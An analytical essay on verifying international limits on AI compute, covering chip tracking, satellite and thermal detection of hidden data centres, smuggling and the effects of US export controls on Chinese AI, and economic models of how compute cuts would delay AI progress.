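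An error in a count also differs from a hidden share, because agencies can overestimate a rival's arsenal as well as underestimate it. A median error of 15% means that half the errors were larger, and a government that has spent a year preparing to cheat is unlikely to be a median case. The reduction from 15% to 5% is Clymer's judgement.

That judgement seems reasonable for large data centres. A data centre draws power and gives off heat the whole time it is training a model, whereas a missile can sit idle for years and still be useful. Data centres also need chips from a handful of suppliers. Under an agreement, inspectors would start from declarations and could ask for access, which analysts counting a hostile army's tanks usually couldn't do.

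The comparison with tanks works less well for small data centres because they look much like any other commercial building, whereas tanks are easy to recognise.

### Following the chips

Sales records are the best place to start looking. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for, or about 5% of the world's stock. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

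Knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal where they are. Epoch AI has matched only 15% of them to particular sites, though it used public sources and looked only for large sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* describes a database, updated in November 2026, that combines satellite images with building permits. Its September ranking put the largest operating site, Colossus 2, at an estimated 946 megawatts (MW) of IT power. A site of that size would be hard to overlook, but in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that it will miss some obscure sites, and that the many data centres below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of compute. That search covered the United States, where permits and news reports are easy to get.

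Records also go out of date when owners resell chips or smugglers move them. New chips are easier to track. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only three companies make that memory. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think that governments could track every new chip from the factory and, in the worst case, halt production. If governments tracked every new chip, investigators would only have to find chips sold before the agreement began.

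### What shows from outside

Analysts studying satellite images look mainly for cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and can fit in a building of 2,000 square metres, but it needs large chillers or rows of cooling towers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on such a small building stands out.

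A data centre a tenth of that size can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. One a hundredth of that size fits in a 12-metre container cooled by ordinary air-conditioning units.

| H100-equivalents | Power | How it looks from above | Largest run in six months | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large industrial site | 6×10²⁶ FLOP | About 60 times GPT-4 |
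| 10,000 | 10 MW | Unusual cooling for its size | 6×10²⁵ FLOP | About 6 times GPT-4 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Like a hospital or hotel | 6×10²⁴ FLOP | More than DeepSeek-R1 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive | 6×10²³ FLOP | About the same as Covenant-72B |

The training figures assume 40% of peak speed. The figure for GPT-4, about 10²⁵ FLOP, comes from a comparison in *AI 2027*.

The 10 MW threshold is based on a single public analysis, a 2025 image classifier that Clymer built. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may have much better methods. But nobody had deliberately hidden these sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out if they are actively concealed. The recognition rate also doesn't count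 false alarms, which could overwhelm a search of a whole country.

Heat can show whether a building is in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests looking for buildings whose temperature barely changes between day and night, and rates this as feasible in under a year. SatVu (2025), a company that sells thermal satellite images, published one with a resolution of 3.5 metres that shows the cooling systems and substations of a bitcoin-mining data centre in Texas, but it already knew where the site was. Cryptocurrency mines look a lot like AI data centres from outside, and American officials have identified 137 such mines with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW.

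AI data centres are also hard to identify from electricity records, because mines, cold stores and some factories use power at a steady rate day and night too. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, and the number above 0.1 MW at between 10,000 and 30,000. Inspectors could plausibly visit every site above 10 MW, but would have trouble visiting 30,000. They would also need a rival government to let them see its electricity records.

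### People who would know

A hidden data centre needs builders, technicians and researchers, any of whom might talk. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues list whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence as separate layers of verification. These need little new technology, so governments could start them before most of the devices that attach to chips are ready. But Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well any of the three would work. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people lie. A smaller site needs fewer people, so it is also harder to find this way.

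Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals, including those of Baker and colleagues and those in Harack's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They found that most of the methods were slight variations on one another and that none of the proposals included an assessment of whether they would still work as sites got smaller. Some of the monitoring capability may also still need to be built, since IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies "develop and operationalize" their own means of monitoring AI compute.

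Several weak methods of detecting hidden computing sites can be effective together. If sales records, satellites and informants each had a 50% chance of exposing a site, and their failures were independent, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one succeeded. A well-run state project would probably make all three fail together, though, so the real figure would be lower.

No public evidence comes close to showing that a verifier could limit a rival's hidden compute to 0.1% of its total. A few per cent seems a more sensible assumption for a state that prepares in advance. 5% is probably too high for a company hiding chips from its own government, because investigators can demand the company's invoices and electricity bills and question its staff under oath.

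### Foreign, military and small-scale computing

A government doesn't have to search for chips that its own rules exempt, but they count towards the unmonitored share just as much.

Countries outside an agreement are the clearest source of computing power beyond the restriction. According to Astral Codex Ten, no country besides the United States and China "really has the ability to do much with AI". That may be right about the frontier, but it is less reassuring about older capabilities, because 10,000 H100-equivalents could match GPT-4's training compute in a month at the speeds in the table. In Plan A, the other countries agree to follow the rules in return for access to AI systems, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth.

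A government can often restrict chips abroad through the company that owns them. Amazon, for example, has data centres in the Middle East. Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* describes Iranian drone strikes on three of them and calls such buildings "costly to conceal". An American order to Amazon could cover these data centres unless the host country objected. Chips that belong to a foreign government or a local company are harder to restrict.

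A military exemption could undermine the restriction more than a secret site of the same size, because an army could gather its chips openly in one building, connect them with the fastest cables and buy more every year. An exempt cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be only 0.5% of the world's stock, but it could train a model with 60 times GPT-4's compute in six months. Governments will probably still want such an exemption. Harack expects detailed rules on AI-enabled devices in areas such as weapons to face severe political difficulties. A limit on the size of exempt data centres might be easier to agree on, since inspectors could check it without learning what the computers were doing.

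Ten of the 16-chip clusters that MIRI's draft treaty leaves unmonitored could together reach its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in six months. The draft includes a limit on network speed to prevent this. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* explains that 25 gigabits a second was chosen because it is slower than the links between AI chips but faster than almost any home connection. That is more than 200 times the upload speed reported for Covenant-72B, so the speed limit would do little to prevent low-communication training.

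Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer chips out of their analysis. If a gaming card ran at a fifth of an H100's speed, 1,000 of them could in theory perform about 1.3×10²⁴ operations in six months. Their small memories and slow connections would make this much harder in practice. Even if it worked, the training run would be far below the frontier, so consumer chips matter more to a treaty with very low limits than to a policy aimed at the leading companies.

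### What 1% or 5% could train in six months

The largest possible run depends heavily on whose chips escape.

| Unmonitored share | Of the world's 20 million | Of OpenAI's 1.7 million | Of China's 1.12 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP | 1.1×10²⁶ FLOP | 7×10²⁵ FLOP |
| 5% | 6×10²⁷ FLOP | 5×10²⁶ FLOP | 3.5×10²⁶ FLOP |

These figures treat all the chips as H100-equivalents and assume they work on one run, over fast links, for the whole six months, with none set aside for experiments. They again assume 40% of peak speed. Using the lower speeds that Epoch AI assumes for pretraining could cut every figure by more than half, and spreading the chips over several sites would reduce the figures further.

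Companies rarely disclose how much compute a recent training run used, but the size of OpenAI's fleet allows a rough estimate. If the fleet grew steadily through 2025, it averaged about 900,000 H100-equivalents. A twentieth of that, running all year at the same 40% utilization, would provide about 6×10²⁶ FLOP for all the company's final training runs combined. Fourfold growth would bring the 2026 total to somewhat over 2×10²⁷ FLOP.

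By this estimate, a project with 5% of China's chips could in six months do more than half as much training as all of OpenAI's final runs in 2025. It could probably produce a model of roughly the 2025 generation, especially if it already knew which methods worked, but it would fall well short of an unrestricted leader in 2026. A project with 5% of the world's chips could do more training than that leader's final runs, though gathering a million chips in secret seems very difficult.

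If inspectors tracked every new chip and the world's stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, a hidden million chips would fall from 5% of the total to 2% after one year and 0.8% after two. But better methods would make each operation on those chips more productive. If methods improved threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the hidden million could do after two years what would have taken nine million chips at the start.

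This is one reason Plan A restricts research into better methods while letting monitored compute grow. According to a reply in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, algorithms spread to covert projects, unlike compute. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that letting compute grow builds up "dry tinder", a huge stock of chips that governments could quickly turn to capabilities research if the agreement collapsed. His objection matters most for agreements meant to last many years. If a restriction lasted only a year, the main concern would be how many chips had gone missing before the first inspection.

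## What export controls did to AI training in China

The closest thing to a real test of restricting compute began in October 2022, when the United States limited exports of advanced AI chips to China. Unlike the measures discussed so far, the export controls covered only what one country could buy. Chinese companies could still train whatever they liked on chips they already owned, made themselves or rented abroad, and American companies kept training at full speed.

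### Four years of changing rules

The first rule covered chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling versions with slower links in China, and DeepSeek used one of these, the H800, to train the model underlying R1. The US Commerce Department tightened the rule in October 2023, so Nvidia designed the H20, which does far fewer operations per second. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China spent almost $18 billion on H20s, for computing power equivalent to only about 220,000 H100s.

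| American decision | What happened to supply | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022: first controls | Nvidia switched to chips with slower links | Months |
| October 2023: tighter controls | Nvidia switched to the H20 | Months |
| April 2025: licences required for the H20 | Legal exports paused | Almost none |
| July 2025: H20 restrictions lifted | China restricted imports, and sales did not resume | No recovery |
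| December 2025: H200 sales announced | First deliveries reached China in August 2026 | 8 months |

The H200 is more powerful than the H20, and a rule issued in January 2026 let US officials approve its sale to China case by case. The Institute for Progress estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips. Companies applied to sell 3.4 million, and by May officials had approved more than 879,000, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The US records listed the approved chips as not yet shipped. Deliveries were still negligible in July, according to Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026).

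By then the Chinese government was a bigger obstacle to chip sales than the US government. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of US-licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong because China, which wants to depend less on American technology, had not approved their import.

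Congress is moving to tighten the rules again. One of the three chip measures in the defence bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

### How much computing power China got

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Smuggled chips are the least certain part of China's total. Epoch AI averaged two estimates to get 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled in by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

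The first estimate starts with about 282,000 H100-equivalents of chips that prosecutors and journalists say left the legal supply chain. Two cases account for nine-tenths of this total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, and Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. It then scaled the total up, assuming that investigators notice only about a quarter of all smuggling, and reached a median estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

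The second estimate starts with the black market inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could be about 200 to 12,000. After adding chips that bypass these sellers, it got a median of 700,000 chips.

These numbers are rough. Investigators could be noticing anywhere from 10% to 80% of smuggling, and the combined range is narrower than either original range partly because of averaging. A ChinaTalk analyst's estimate of 452,000 is weak confirmation because it and Epoch AI's second method both drew on the same earlier work by CNAS. Trade records provide more independent evidence. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

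Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million H100-equivalents to China, which is roughly what the country bought legally or made itself. Adding the smuggled chips brings the total to about 1.8 million, or 9% of the world's stock. Smugglers would then have supplied more than a third of China's AI compute.

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal imports and domestic chips, to the end of 2025 | about 1.1 million |
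| Smuggled chips, to the end of 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Huawei's production in 2026 | 880,000 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Nvidia's production in 2026, for comparison | 23 million |

Companies had a strong financial reason to buy smuggled chips. At the manufacturer's prices, the diverted Supermicro servers cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with about $82,000 for the H20s. Black-market prices could be twice as high, but the smuggled servers were still much cheaper for training. This comparison understates the H20's value for inference, where its fast memory helps.

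### Huawei's memory problem

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia, and Huawei's best chip is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100. Measured in total computing power, Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's.

The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor. Chinese factories make enough of it for only about 240,000 of this year's chips. Another 510,000 use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in, and the remaining 750,000 use a slower type. Epoch AI assumes the stockpile will run out this year. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

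Export controls took years to fully affect Huawei's production because the company could keep building chips from parts it already had. The controls may now have more effect than at any time since 2022. The Institute for Progress estimates that if no chips were exported or smuggled to China, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China.

### Renting abroad, and signs of shortage

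American rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips in other countries, and these totals exclude those chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available to rent commercially. Other customers use most of them, but if Chinese companies rented even a tenth, China's total of 1.8 million would grow by half. Chinese companies can also own chips abroad, and most of the H200s that each may buy have to stay outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

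Chinese developers have complained of a chip shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips, not money. Their purchases are probably better evidence than their statements. Buyers paid black-market premiums for smuggled chips, and American companies expected Chinese customers to buy 3.4 million more. According to Epoch AI, developers prefer Western chips because the software for Chinese ones is unstable and poorly documented.

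### The gap between the best models

One way to measure how far China is behind is to find when an American model first reached a Chinese model's score. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the same score in March, so DeepSeek was about eight months behind. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average from 2023 to the end of 2025, and that the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

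The gap between Chinese models and the frontier seems to have narrowed a little in 2026, but estimates differ. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute put the same model and another Chinese one four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

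Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best models with downloadable weights, most of which are Chinese, scored 8 points lower than closed ones and trailed them by four months. But the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months. Some of the disagreement about the gap comes from how people convert scores into time.

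The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) presented the model as a sign that China had caught up. Kimi K3 beat every other model on a test in which people judge the design of web pages and apps, but its results on harder tests were much less impressive.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Top American models |
|---|---|---|
| Code Arena (web design and front-end code) | 1,679 | 1,631 |
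| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard maths) | about 39% | close to 90% |
| British and American tests of hacking ability | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |

The first two results come from The Decoder and the third from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Even on the benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of 35 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*).

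Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched an American model 93 days after that model appeared, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The Kimi model was still 11 to 12 points behind the best closed models on a separate index.

Chinese models therefore seem to trail American ones by about three to eight months in general ability as of late 2026, and by more on the hardest maths and on hacking. All these comparisons use released models, so they would understate the gap if American companies had better models they hadn't released.

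### Did the controls work?

The case that export controls failed is that China had about a tenth of the world's AI compute, yet its best models stayed within about a year of the frontier and may now be closer. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the difference in performance fell to 2.7%, from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded after Kimi K3's release that China had caught up. But percentage gaps tend to shrink as all the models approach the top of a test, and Kimi K3's results in maths and hacking suggest it hasn't caught up.

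Supporters of the controls reply that the gap never closed. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire argues for keeping the controls because Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia. On this view, Chinese companies with unlimited chips would have matched or overtaken American ones.

Nobody knows how far behind China would have been without the controls. Epoch AI's comparison starts in 2023, after the controls began, so it doesn't show the gap before then. Funding may also explain part of the gap, since private investment in AI was 23 times higher in the United States than in China. The controls delayed Chinese models by about seven months on average if those models would otherwise have matched American ones, and by less if they would have trailed anyway.

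European companies offer a rough comparison because they could buy any chips they could afford. Mistral, a French developer, released a model in May 2025 that scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index, below the 139.3 that DeepSeek-R1 had scored four months earlier. This suggests that access to chips was not the main reason followers trailed the leaders. It doesn't show that the controls had no effect, because Mistral has had its own problems, including much less money than the American leaders.

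### Learning from the leader

A third possibility is that the controls slowed Chinese research considerably, but Chinese developers made up much of the loss by copying. They can read published methods or use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

Figures for training compute fit this explanation. Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 145.1 on Epoch AI's index. xAI's Grok 4, released four months earlier, scored 147.4, a gap of only about two months' progress. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took roughly 120 times as much compute. That estimate is speculative, and Grok 4 used an unusually large amount of compute, but GPT-5 took about 16 times as much as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored only 5 points higher. Something other than compute must have helped Moonshot a great deal, though better methods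 of its own could be part of the reason.

The AI Futures Project favours the copying explanation. It puts the American lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because there would be no new American models to distil and fewer American methods to borrow. China would then be advancing at between a third and two-thirds of the frontier's pace. The group presents the one-year estimate as its own judgement and gives no measurement of how much Chinese progress comes from distillation.

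I find copying the most plausible of the three explanations, but 

the evidence for it is circumstantial. Three kinds of data would help to test it.

Records of which model outputs Chinese developers trained on would show how much they rely on distillation. A sustained cut in their access to American models would also show this, because the gap between Chinese and American models should then widen if distillation matters. Kimi K3's uneven scores are consistent with distillation, but a developer that concentrated on popular tests would get similar results.

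Full accounts of the compute Chinese companies used, including for experiments and on rented chips, would show whether they achieved such strong results with so little compute. If they had rented several million H100-equivalents, the controls would have failed to restrict their access to compute.

According to the British estimates, the gap shrank in the year after the H20 ban of April 2025. This counts against a strong short-term effect, because the gap should have grown if chips were holding Chinese developers back. But smuggling grew quickly in 2025, so total supply may not have fallen much.

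### What this means for a faster, broader restriction

China's experience probably understates how much a restriction on every leading developer would slow frontier training. Chinese developers could always copy methods and outputs from leading American companies, but a restriction that also bound those companies would slow the work being copied. China's experience therefore doesn't show that cutting everyone's compute tenfold would delay the frontier by only half a year.

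A restriction on how companies use their chips, such as a cap on training, would also work sooner than a ban on buying them, because it would cover existing chips from the first day. A purchase ban, like a control built only into new chips, leaves existing chips running, and these stay useful for years. This gave Chinese companies time to find alternatives.

Leakage also took time to build up. CNAS thought smuggling was still fairly limited in late 2023. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute rose from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. A restriction that lasted only six months might therefore leak less than the export controls did, if nobody had prepared for it. One that lasted several years would need much better enforcement.

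By the end of 2025, smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's stock, which supports the assumption that a few per cent could escape a restriction. But smugglers only had to get the chips past customs, because selling them isn't illegal in China and dealers advertised them openly online. Hiding the same number from inspectors inside the country would be much harder.

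## From less computing power to months of delay

Chinese developers had about a tenth of the world's AI compute and still trailed by well under a year on average, so a cut in compute doesn't cause a proportional delay. The length of the delay depends on how much progress comes from compute and how much from better methods, and on whether methods keep improving when researchers have fewer chips for experiments.

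### Effective compute

The usual model has one equation:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is how much a given number of operations achieves compared with what the same number achieved at an earlier date. If new methods get the same result from a third of the operations, efficiency has tripled, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP achieves what would have taken 3×10²⁵ FLOP with the old methods.

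According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, each year the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold and efficiency has improved two- to sixfold. If efficiency improves threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year (5 × 3).

If a government froze training compute and efficiency kept tripling every year, a developer would need ln 15 ÷ ln 3, or about 2.5 years, to make what used to be one year's progress. After the first year of the freeze, it would have made about 4.9 months of ordinary progress and be 7.1 months behind.

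| Efficiency gain per year | Ordinary progress made in a year of frozen compute | Delay after that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.6 months | 8.4 months |
| 3 times | 4.9 months | 7.1 months |
| 6 times | 6.3 months | 5.7 months |
| 10 times | 7.1 months | 4.9 months |

The delay shrinks as methods improve faster, because compute then contributes a smaller part of the total.

If a restriction instead cuts training compute tenfold once and then lets it grow again, the delay is ln 10 ÷ ln 15 of a year, or about ten months. It stays that long as long as methods keep improving at the old rate.

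The threefold figure is less certain than its frequent use suggests. The safety report's range comes from a 2024 study, and the estimate of about threefold in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is also from 2024. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, got about 3.5-fold from their own analysis, which relies on two families of open models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried a more direct method, looking for models that matched earlier ones with less training compute. The yearly savings ranged from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold. The paper calls this method quite unreliable because there are so few examples.

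People often confuse algorithmic efficiency with the falling price of running models. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. That cost also falls when chips get cheaper, when serving software improves, and when a company uses a large model's outputs to train a small one, even though the company still had to pay for the large model. Using the 13-fold figure in the table would wrongly cut the delay from 7.1 months to 4.6.

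### When research slows as well

So far efficiency has improved at the same rate whatever happens to compute, which would be roughly right for a restriction that touched only final training runs. But researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Whitfill and colleagues therefore use a standard economic model of how ideas accumulate:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the compute used for experiments, λ sets how much running more experiments helps, and β sets how much harder it gets to find ideas as methods improve. When E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If compute for experiments stopped growing, efficiency would therefore improve more and more slowly.

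The illustration below sets λ to 0.5 and β to 0.73, values that reproduce threefold gains when compute grows fivefold a year. It then freezes either training compute alone or all research compute.

| Length of freeze | Delay if only training compute is frozen | Delay if all research compute is frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7 months | 8 months |
| 2 years | 14 months | 18 months |
| 3 years | 21 months | 29 months |

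In the first year the difference is only about a month, because a freeze takes away growth that hasn't happened yet. It matters much more for a restriction meant to last several years.

Whitfill and colleagues modeled the effect of a slowdown in compute growth that appears in OpenAI's own spending projections and was not ordered by any government. In those projections, compute grows quickly until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They measured progress by METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with 50% reliability. In their model, the slower growth delayed agents from reaching a one-month time horizon from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay was seven years.

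These dates depend on the assumption that compute, rather than the supply of researchers, limits progress. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. The 2026 evidence below makes the assumption harder to rely on.

### What a fivefold cut would do

A restriction could also take away compute that researchers already have. One published guess is that a fivefold cut would slow algorithmic progress by a factor of about 2 if humans do the research, and 3.5 if AI does it.

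The guess uses the Cobb-Douglas form, which economists use for output that needs two inputs:

research output = labour^a × compute^b

If compute and labour both have exponents of 0.5 and labour is unchanged, a fivefold cut in compute divides output by 5^0.5, or about 2.2. Survey answers collected for *AI 2027* imply a compute exponent of about 0.43, in which case the same cut divides output by about 2.

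If AI does all the research, the cut also leaves fewer AI researchers, because they run on the same chips. Having a fifth as many slows research less than having each one work five times more slowly, since large teams duplicate work and wait for one another. The guess therefore includes a further exponent of 0.5 on the number of AI researchers. The total exponent on compute becomes 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75, and 5^0.75 is about 3.3. The published figure is 3.5, rounded up partly because a shortage of compute might also make each AI researcher somewhat slower.

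The length of the delay depends on where the company makes its cuts. Suppose it used 10% of its research compute for final runs and 90% for experiments, roughly the split that Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI. If it cut both to a fifth and human researchers then improved methods at half the previous pace, it would need nearly three years just to train a new model from scratch that matched its current best.

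The company would probably protect the final training run instead. Experiments would then get half of the remaining compute, a ninefold cut, and progress on methods would be about a third as fast. If the company's compute then stayed flat for a year, it would make 1.6 months of ordinary progress and end the year more than ten months behind. With automated researchers, the delay would be about eleven months. A fivefold cut in all research compute is therefore a serious restriction even if the company adapts well.

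### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

Using the Cobb-Douglas form means assuming that labour can always replace compute at the same exchange rate in percentage terms. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another, and it equals 1 in the Cobb-Douglas case. Replacement is easier when σ is above 1 and harder when it is below 1, where the inputs are complements and a shortage of one limits what the other can do.

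Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If the companies responded by shifting strongly towards compute, that would suggest compute and researchers are good substitutes.

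Their basic model gave a σ of 2.58. They then allowed for the growth of frontier models, which meant that testing an idea near full scale took more compute every year. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that labour can't replace frontier-scale experiments at all.

The table shows how much this matters for a fivefold cut, assuming that labour and compute start out equally important and that the pace of progress is proportional to research output.

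| σ | Slowdown with the same labour | Labour needed to restore the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 1.8 times | 2.2 times as much |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.2 times | 5 times as much |
| 0.5 | 3 times | No amount is enough |
| Close to 0 | 5 times | No amount is enough |

The guess that progress would halve holds up fairly well unless compute and labour are strong complements. The values in the last column vary far more, and they are the relevant ones if AI can supply almost unlimited research labour.

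The data can't show which row is right. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" if that ratio changed much over the decade.

In their second model, how fast a company finds new methods depends on the number of near-frontier experiments it can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute of a frontier run. A cap on the largest run alone would make each of these experiments smaller, so the company could run more of them and might even find new methods faster than before. This is another reason to cap total research compute as well.

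### Can researchers learn enough from small models?

A limit on traffic between racks wouldn't stop experiments that fit inside a single rack. In *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, Clymer suggests that a developer could train thousands of small models at once, perhaps one about the size of GPT-3 on each rack every few hours. Only the results would have to travel between racks.

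"Every few hours" is right only if he means training a model as good as GPT-3. Training GPT-3 took about 3×10²³ FLOP, which would take a rack of 100 H100s three months. After six years of efficiency tripling annually, the same rack could train an equally capable model in about three hours.

Such experiments are useful only if methods that work on small models also work on large ones. Whitfill and Wu give the example of a developer that can learn what it needs from experiments a thousandth the size of a frontier run. A rack of 100 H100s is a thousandth of a 100,000-chip cluster, so isolated racks would be enough for that developer.

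History gives some reason to doubt this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured how the benefits of several past improvements changed with model size, then extrapolated to the compute available in 2023. The total gain was about 3,360-fold. Replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and data contributed another factor of 3.7. Improvements that helped equally at every scale contributed a factor of only 2.6.

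A researcher confined to small models might therefore have badly underestimated the transformer. The result also affects the effective-compute model, because some of what analysts count as algorithmic progress appears only when compute grows. A freeze would slow that part of the progress even if researchers had as many chips for experiments as before.

Whitfill and colleagues found a more regular pattern in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Within each family, time horizon rose with training compute over about four orders of magnitude, along nearly the same line on a logarithmic scale. A single slope explained 91% of the variation. This suggests that small models can help predict large ones, but both families are transformers, so the test is weak evidence about a radically new design.

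Developers could probably still make good progress on data, training recipes and software inside isolated racks, since they already rely on small tests for that research. Research on new architectures would be riskier. A company might have to choose between several promising designs without a large run to compare them, and a wrong choice would waste months of slow training.

### AI is already speeding up the research

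All these estimates assume a historical pace that no longer seems to hold at the leading companies. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident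 that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it.

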